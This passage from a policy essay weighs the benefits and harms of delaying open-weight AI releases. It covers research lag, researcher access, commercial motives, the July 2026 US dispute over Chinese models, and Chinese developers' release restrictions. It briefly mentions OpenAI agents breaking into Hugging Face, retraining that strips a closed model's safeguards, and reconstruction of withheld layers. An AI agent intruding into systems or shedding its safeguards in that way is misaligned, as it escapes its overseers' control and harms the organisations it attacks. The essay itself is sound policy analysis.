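In other fields, papers also tend to test models well behind the frontier. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers that evaluate language models in areas such as medicine, law and coding. It found that the median paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points lower on Epoch AI's index than the best model then available. Epoch put the best open models only 8 points behind. However, most papers did not give a date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that did give a date, the gap was just 3.52 points. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language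 model research* (2026) found that the newest model in a medical paper was about 18 months old on average by mid-2026, up from four months in early 2023.

Safety researchers may keep up with new models better than doctors do, and some findings remain true for newer models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) warns that a model's age alone doesn't show whether a finding about a mechanism still holds. Even so, a delay of a few months can do little harm to research that typically starts a year or more after a model's release.

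A delay also need not cover the models most researchers use. The commenter on Greenblatt's post stressed that publishing the best small model is a different decision from publishing a frontier model. A rule could exempt models below some capability level, and a developer could still distil a small model from a large one and publish only the small one. Delaying every open release would be much worse for research without making society much safer.

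### Questions that small models cannot answer

Some behaviour appears only in highly capable models. A model too weak to break into Hugging Face, for example, is of little use for studying why OpenAI's agents did so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites two studies as evidence that R1, a large open model, has already enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

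Results from small models can also mislead. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no general relationship between a model's size and how well it withstood attacks. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family but less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families. Someone who had studied only Gemma would have predicted the wrong trend for the other three.

Similarly, a pretraining filter that works at 6.9 billion parameters might let through too much for a model a hundred times larger, because larger models may learn a subject from fewer examples. To test this, researchers would have to train a very large model from scratch, with and without the filter. Earlier access to someone else's weights would not help, because the filtering has to happen before training.

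For work that does need a large open model, how much a delay slows it depends on whether an older model is good enough. Researchers who want to read the activations of a capable model can already download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. But if a new kind of deception appeared in closed models, outsiders could not examine its internal causes until an open model behaved the same way, and each month of delay would add a month to their wait. Few projects are like this, but they could be among the most important.

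An equally capable open model might still be a poor substitute for the closed one. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a median violation rate of 72.8 per cent for 46 open models and 23.7 per cent for 26 closed ones. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found no such clear division in its tests of AI agents, where the open GLM-5.1 was safer than several closed models. The two results probably differ because the studies used different models and tasks. Both show that models' safety can differ widely, so studying GLM will only partly explain why Claude behaves as it does.

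### Access without publication

Developers could let outsiders study closed models without publishing their weights. Greenblatt thought better access for safety researchers would make open weights substantially less valuable. Some developers already let customers retrain a model through a paid service, and researchers have used such services to show that retraining can undo a closed model's safeguards too. But the developer can screen the training data, and Miller and colleagues found that these services allow only limited retraining and reveal very little of a model's internals. They think developers have reasons to limit access, since wider access could expose trade secrets and reduce revenue.

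Outside evaluators can answer many questions about what a model does. FAR.AI could tell from its prompts which closed models' safeguards failed, but not what went wrong inside the models.

Government institutes can get deeper access to closed models, as AISI did when it tested some with their safeguards switched off. But AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work requires access to model weights. Few outside groups have better access to closed models than AISI, so its need for open-weight models is good evidence that special access has not replaced them.

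A developer could also publish most of a model's layers and run the rest on its own machines. This would let researchers examine much of the model while the developer kept some control over its use. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part when it is small, and that passing data back and forth slows the model down.

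All these arrangements let the developer or a government decide who may study the model. This restriction is hardest on university researchers, who helped to write nearly 90 per cent of the papers that needed weights in Miller and colleagues' sample. It also affects foreign researchers. Chinese organisations contributed to 38 per cent of those papers, and in June 2026 the American government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's strongest models. A developer might also refuse access to someone whose findings could embarrass it. Even a researcher who is given access may produce results that nobody else can check, because a second team would need the same permission and the same version of the model.

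People who study tamper resistance need the weights of a model that is about to become public. A developer that held back an open model for six months could give the weights to several independent teams in the meantime. The delay would speed up their research, and they could report their results in time for the developer to improve any safeguards that did not survive retraining. Each extra copy would increase the risk of a leak, but a leak would do less lasting harm than usual because the developer intended to publish the weights anyway.

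## Whether the window protects incumbent firms

The lag makes defenders and researchers wait for an open model, but it benefits the developers of closed ones. Until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, customers who need that level of ability have to buy it from one of a few firms. Critics argue that these months of exclusivity let closed developers set higher prices, and that the developers' warnings about open models help preserve that exclusivity.

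The charge that the window protects incumbent firms combines two claims, that open models reduce what closed developers can earn and that safety arguments persuade governments to restrict open models. Both could be true even if the dangers are real. The formula for the value of a lag includes attacks prevented but not profit, so the same lag could increase Anthropic's earnings and also protect hospitals. The charge still matters because much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from firms that sell closed models.

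### What a month of exclusivity is worth

Many companies can host a model once its weights are published, and competition between them pushes its price towards the cost of running it. The developer of a closed model controls who can sell it, so the developer can charge more, and uses part of the difference to pay for training.

The price gap depends heavily on which models one compares. The first two rows below use July 2025 prices from TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. The last two use AISI's costs per cyber task.

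| Comparison | Closed | Open-weight | Closed price as a multiple of open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's comparable models and Kimi K2, per million tokens of input | $2.00 | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| The same models, per million tokens of output | $8.00 | $2.50 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, per task | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, per task | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

Open weights explain only part of the price gap. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, from November 2026, is closed, yet TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) lists it at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, less than OpenAI charged 16 months earlier. By Alibaba's unverified figures, it scored 75.7 on one coding benchmark, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. Chinese developers evidently price low whether or not they release their weights. David Nicholson, an analyst at Futurum Group, suggested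 in TechTarget that they might be dumping, or selling below cost to win the market. Independent hosts have much less reason to do that, so their prices are a better guide to what an open model costs to run.

When an open equivalent appears, the closed developer's loss depends on how many customers would switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model earns $100 million a month and costs $40 million to run. If 20 per cent of its customers leave, the developer loses $20 million in revenue and saves $8 million in running costs, so it is $12 million a month worse off. If a 30 per cent price cut would keep every customer, it would cost $30 million a month, so the developer does better to let the 20 per cent go. If 60 per cent would leave, losing them would cost $36 million, so it does better to cut the price. An extra month of lag is therefore worth $12 million to this firm if 20 per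 cent of customers would switch and $30 million if 60 per cent would. It is worth less if the firm already has a newer model that its customers prefer.

Software developers can switch models very quickly. OpenRouter is a platform that gives them access to many companies' models. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model there in the week after its release on 17 October, processing about 33.6 trillion tokens. Some of its users may have moved from older DeepSeek models, though, and token counts overstate cheap models' share of spending. If customers split their tokens equally between two models, the cheaper one gets only 2 per cent of the spending when the other costs 45 times as much per token, and 29 per cent when the other costs 2.5 times as much.

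Large companies and consumers have been slower to switch to Chinese models. According to an East Asia Forum article summarised in The Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls*, most large enterprises buy directly from American providers or through the major American cloud platforms, where Chinese models have made much less headway. Estimated downloads of DeepSeek's consumer app fell from 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026. The article attributes this to distrust of Chinese censorship, because the censorship remains in the weights even when a customer runs the model privately.

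TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes American firms turning to Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM to save money, while Chinese customers buy access to Claude from unofficial resellers for as little as a tenth of the official price. These customers could use cheap open models at home but still want Claude, so it evidently keeps some of its value when it competes with open models.

Companies can also buy or rent hardware and run an open model themselves. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks this will become cheaper than paying by the token sooner than people assume, at least for simple and mid-range work. Lambert's estimate of $10,000 a day for 100 H100 chips works out to about $100 a day for one. A company paying $2 per million tokens would break even at 50 million tokens a day, if one chip could run a good enough model at that speed. Few small firms use that many tokens, but a large software company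 might.

The economic claim is right about the direction, but the evidence is strongest for developers and cost-conscious firms and much weaker for the large corporate customers who are probably worth most to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The dispute of July 2026

The political dispute intensified in the two weeks after the launch on 16 July of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price. On 19 July David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, wrote that the biggest closed developers already dominated revenue from AI models and wanted the government to remove their competition, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*.

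The next day, Axios reported that the administration was considering steps that could block Americans from using advanced Chinese models. Hindustan Times summarises the options that officials had discussed since 2025. The Commerce Department could put Chinese developers on its Entity List, and American companies would then probably need a licence to use those developers' technology. An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted legal liability for failures.

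Officials might not have needed a formal ban to deter companies from using Chinese models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes a source who expected slower pressure through procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public campaigns against companies that used the models. It also quotes Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, who had predicted that officials would "create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) cites experts who saw the plans as an attempt to protect an American monopoly, though it was written for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious side in the dispute.

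The same week, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions. On 23 July nearly 200 startups asked the White House not to restrict open models, and the next day 25 companies and groups published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that the three leading closed developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had not signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising the letter and considers the worry about restrictions reasonable after the government suspended Fable 5 in June.

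The letter, which Microsoft hosts, argues that open weights spare organisations from "paying frontier-model prices for every task", create competition among developers, cloud companies and application makers, and protect customers from depending on a single supplier. It asks the government for wider access to computing power, shared training data and tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. It does not identify a capability level at which a developer should keep its weights private.

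Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not, and Sacks and others accused it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei replied in a statement Anthropic published on Monday 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and said it would do nothing about misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

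Amodei asked for three other things: strict controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He wrote that this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. His secondary concern was misuse by hackers and terrorists.

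The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a later, less flattering account of the lobbying from The New York Times. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, and that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had organised against them. The administration backed off after the outcry, at least for now. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money.

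That report is consistent with Amodei's denial. A company can lobby for chip controls and penalties for distillation, which restrict Chinese rivals, without asking for a ban on open weights. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper, so what it asked for in private is not publicly known. The effects of its public requests are easier to judge.

### How Anthropic's requests would affect its rivals

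Chip controls would hurt Chinese developers, which make the strongest open models and put the most pressure on Anthropic's prices. They would also reduce Nvidia's sales. OpenAI and Google would gain at least as much as Anthropic. The controls would probably lengthen the lag, because Chinese developers already have far less computing power. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs so far used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold for frontier-scale models in several laws and proposals.

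Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that a shortage of chips makes it hard for Chinese firms to serve customers while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets other companies supply the computing power. Tighter chip controls could therefore leave Chinese developers with weaker models but more reason to publish the weights.

Action against distillation would most directly protect what Anthropic sells. Training on a stronger model's answers takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities independently, so a rival can avoid part of the cost that Anthropic has to recover through its prices. Amodei thinks distillation cannot put China ahead but can bring it to within a few months of the American frontier. If so, stopping it would lengthen both the lag and the period of exclusivity. Toner told senators that distillation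 was probably not the main reason Chinese developers followed so closely. If that is right, both effects would be smaller.

The timing weakens the accusation against Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and temporarily withdrew it that month, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot had less than seven weeks to collect answers and train on them, so any copying from Fable 5 probably affected only the last stages of training. Copying from earlier Claude models could have contributed more.

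Microsoft and its co-signatories also accept that unlawful extraction from closed models needs a legal response. But they describe distillation in general as a widely used technique, and want narrow rules that don't restrict it. The distinction matters most to small firms, because a rule against training on any rival's output could stop a startup from making a cheap specialised model. A rule against covert operations that use thousands of false accounts would hardly affect them.

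Existing law does not settle where that line should be. Mishcon de Reya considers breach of contract the strongest claim in most cases, ahead of copyright or trade secrets, but a contract does not bind someone who never agreed to it. The firm also thinks AI developers, who have faced lawsuits over training on allegedly pirated books, need to explain why others may not take their models' outputs without permission.

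The request for mandatory testing is formally neutral, since it covers closed models too and would exempt weaker ones from startups and universities. Large firms could still meet it more easily. Moonshot had about $300 million in annual recurring revenue in June, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8*. If testing a model cost $3 million, an invented figure, that would be 1 per cent of annual revenue for a company of that size and 0.03 per cent for one earning $10 billion.

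The standard for passing matters more than the fee. A closed developer could ask the testers to judge its model with classifiers and monitoring in place. An open-weight developer would have to show that its model was safe without safeguards, because users can remove them. The stricter test reflects a real difference in risk, but it could also allow a closed model to go on sale while an equally capable open-weight model fails. Mishcon de Reya approves of a threshold based on capability but says AI developers should not set it by themselves.

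Amodei wants the tests to be global. If only the United States adopted them, they would burden Meta and other American open-weight developers while Moonshot and DeepSeek released models as before. The attackers he worries about could download the Chinese models, and Anthropic would face less competition at home. Much of the safety case for testing therefore depends on an international agreement that does not yet exist.

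All three requests would help Anthropic commercially to some degree, though less directly than the ban he rejected. Mandatory testing would also impose costs on Anthropic.

### What the signatories stand to gain

The companies behind the letter have equally strong interests. Nvidia sells chips to those who run open models, including thousands of firms that would otherwise rent a closed model from a handful of developers. Amodei's proposed chip controls would also cut Nvidia's sales to China. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power, and one option before the White House was to stop American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers. Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build or distribute open models. DoorDash, Spotify and Uber buy AI, and having an open alternative helps them negotiate lower prices.

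Some of these interests conflict. Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to closed models, and Google develops some of the best. Google's signature suggests either that it expected open models to earn it more in cloud services than they cost it in sales of its own models, or that it thought abstaining would do it too much political harm. CrowdStrike signed in July and in October exposed a campaign that ran mainly on DeepSeek. It sells protection from attackers, so it gains customers when hackers have good tools, but nothing public suggests this influenced its signature.

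OpenAI's position is the hardest to interpret of any signatory's. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese models, yet the company signed a letter against restricting open ones. It told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. It had also published open weights in 2025. By the time it signed, most of the industry had publicly opposed a crackdown, so signing carried little risk and spared it the criticism Anthropic received. Its late signature is therefore weak evidence of what it believes about the dangers.

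The letter's factual claims deserve the same caution as Anthropic's. Its claim that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety comes from firms that would profit if people believed it. The letter supports this claim with an analogy to open-source software but gives no measurements. Amodei's doubts about whether broad access favours defenders rest on a worry about biology that he says testing should resolve.

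### When a motive should lower trust

A firm's commercial motive for making an argument does not show that the argument is wrong. AISI's measurement of how far open models trail on cyber tasks would be the same even if Anthropic had paid for an advertisement quoting it. Anyone can check a published exploit, a benchmark score or a piece of reasoning without knowing who benefits from it. Motive matters when people have to take a firm's word for something, because they are relying on what the firm chose to measure and report.

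Probability makes the effect precise. Let D be the claim that a model is dangerous, and W a firm's warning that it is. After hearing the warning, one should hold odds of

odds(D after W) = odds(D) × P(W if D) / P(W if not D)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 0.25. A careful, disinterested firm would warn 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 30 per cent if it were not. Its warning triples the odds to 0.75, which raises the chance to 43 per cent. A firm that profits from alarm might also warn 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real, but 60 per cent if it were not. Its warning is weaker evidence, because it multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the chance to 27 per cent. If that firm would warn whether or not the danger were real, its warning would leave the chance at 20 per cent.

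A firm's statements about its own products should probably be treated differently from those about its rivals' products. When Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached its CB-1 threshold, it accepted stricter safeguards on something it sells, though the announcement also advertised the model's power. When it compared the open GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, it was describing a competitor's product, so an independent figure such as Barry's should get more weight.

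Requests that would cost a firm money are better evidence of sincerity. The day after his statement, Amodei was among 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies who signed "Pacing the Frontier", another open letter that Willison describes. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately slow automated AI development. If only the leading firms slowed down, they would have less time before open models caught up. But an agreement that held everyone to the same pace could preserve their lead, so the request is not clearly against Anthropic's interest.

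Outside testing is the practical remedy. AISI sells no models, and its findings that open models have weak safeguards and that closed models' safeguards also fail support parts of both cases. If a closed developer's warning relies on unpublished results, governments could ask to see the tests before restricting other developers' models.

### Open-weight developers who hold back

Several Chinese firms that built their reputations on open release have begun to limit what they publish. Such firms should have no use for warnings about open models if those warnings were only a sales tactic of closed developers. The most important outside event was on 16 October, when the Chinese government published a draft of new export controls.

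| Developer | Date in 2026 | What it did | Timing relative to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | August | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety checks | Two months before |
| Moonshot | Late October | Removed cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro | About a week after |
| Tencent | November | Reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 | Less than a month after, or about a month |
| Alibaba | 16 November | Released Qwen4-Max without weights | One month after |
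| DeepSeek | December | Set conditions for publishing future weights | Less than two months after |

Moonshot has given the most detail. It removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the practice environments used in later training, but kept general coding material. The Indian Express reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's internal benchmark for finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. No one has independently verified the figures.

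Filtering doubled the share of the benchmark that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19.0 per cent. The loss was real but modest, and the filtered model still beat its predecessor. Downloaders therefore got a better hacking tool than they had before, though not as good as the one Moonshot could have given them. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a standard that allows an open model to come very close to the best closed one.

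Tencent cut back Hy4's capabilities before releasing it in November. According to Ding and Anderson, its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a threshold where they could do harm. The public accounts give no before-and-after score for Hy4, so we can't tell how much capability Tencent gave up.

DeepSeek's policy goes furthest on paper. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out its three levels:

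| Level | The model's ability | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | None beyond the comparison |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against safety red lines, strict mitigation, explicit approval and a test without guardrails; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
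| L3 | At or above the global frontier | DeepSeek must show an adequate margin between the remaining risk and its red lines, and record this internally |

According to Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*, DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Its levels are a version of the marginal-risk approach, since a model that adds nothing to what people can already download faces the lightest rule. They also account for the lag, because a model that trails the closed frontier is easier to publish than one that matches it. But DeepSeek decides for itself whether the margin is adequate, and the policy is a promise about future releases.

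### Concern, regulation or profit

One explanation for the restraint is that Beijing genuinely fears misuse. 聯合新聞網's *陸開源AI拓展海外市場 北京憂「數據投毒」等風險*, drawing on the New York Times, reports that officials worry hackers, fraudsters or terrorists could use open models to cause harm inside China. In the same article, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the authorities would never let truly dangerous models reach the public without limits. Webster observed in August that officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they presumably considered those risks acceptable. He thought cyber threats to Chinese interests could change their minds.

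The draft export controls are a second possible explanation, and the timing of most of the announcements fits it. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict tools that help discover vulnerabilities. A developer that removes such skills before publishing is less exposed to those rules, and Moonshot and Tencent did so within weeks.

Other parts of the draft cover large models in general. According to ChinaTalk, exporters would need a licence for the weights of a model that passes any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, covering models that were trained on "important data" and also have 2 trillion parameters or rank in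 the top ten. "Important data" is a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security. ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model had passed the training threshold by 20 October, but four had passed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3.

The draft would exempt technology already in the public domain, and the government promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. ChinaTalk saw an incentive for developers to rush out large models before the rule became final. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, on 4 November, while the ministry was still taking comments. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the restrictions would not cover selling certain AI services online. A firm unsure of getting a licence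 for its weights would then have a good reason to sell access to the model instead.

The ministry also probably has purposes other than safety. It cites the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, but ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards advanced cyber abilities as strategic assets. According to Clubic, China had accused Anthropic of raising alarms to push Chinese companies out of the market. China's own draft similarly combines safety with industrial advantage.

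Profit is the third explanation, and it fits Alibaba best. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Qwen4-Max ranked near the top of coding benchmarks and that Alibaba promised to publish smaller versions soon. Giving away small models while selling the best one is an ordinary commercial strategy. Alibaba's use of it predates the draft by more than a year. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* shows that the company kept its flagship closed in September 2025. But in July 2026, when Kimi K3 was drawing attention away from Alibaba, the company promised open weights for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8. Alibaba seems to have based its release policy on competition at least as much as on the danger of its models.

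Open release has always helped these firms commercially. Webster lists attention, investment and talent as benefits, which matter most to a company that is behind or little known. A firm that catches up has more to sell and needs publicity less. Even Moonshot, which was planning to list its shares, gave itself a short period of exclusivity by selling access to Kimi K3 for some days before the date it had promised to release the weights.

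How a company restricts a model helps show why it does so. A company that wanted only revenue would withhold the whole model, as Alibaba did, rather than publish the weights of a model with one skill weakened. Removing cyber data loses Moonshot some customers in security work and earns it nothing directly, so concern or regulation explains that choice better. DeepSeek's levels fit all three motives (revenue, concern and regulation), because they become stricter as a model approaches the global frontier, where it is most dangerous and most valuable to sell.

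Z.ai's two-week delay came before the draft rules and was too short to earn the company much, so it is the clearest example of concern, though also the one that required the least sacrifice. The other cases count against the idea that only closed American firms find the dangers worth acting on. They are weaker evidence that the dangers are large, since a company facing a possible export ban would act the same whether or not it believed in them. The evidence would be stronger if the final rules left open weights alone and Moonshot and Tencent still kept removing cyber data.

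If the leading Chinese firms kept their best weights private, American closed developers could gain more than they would from anything they asked Washington for. By Raschka's December count, the open-weight lag could grow by up to twelve weeks. Prices might change much less, because Chinese firms can compete without publishing weights, as Alibaba does with Qwen4-Max.
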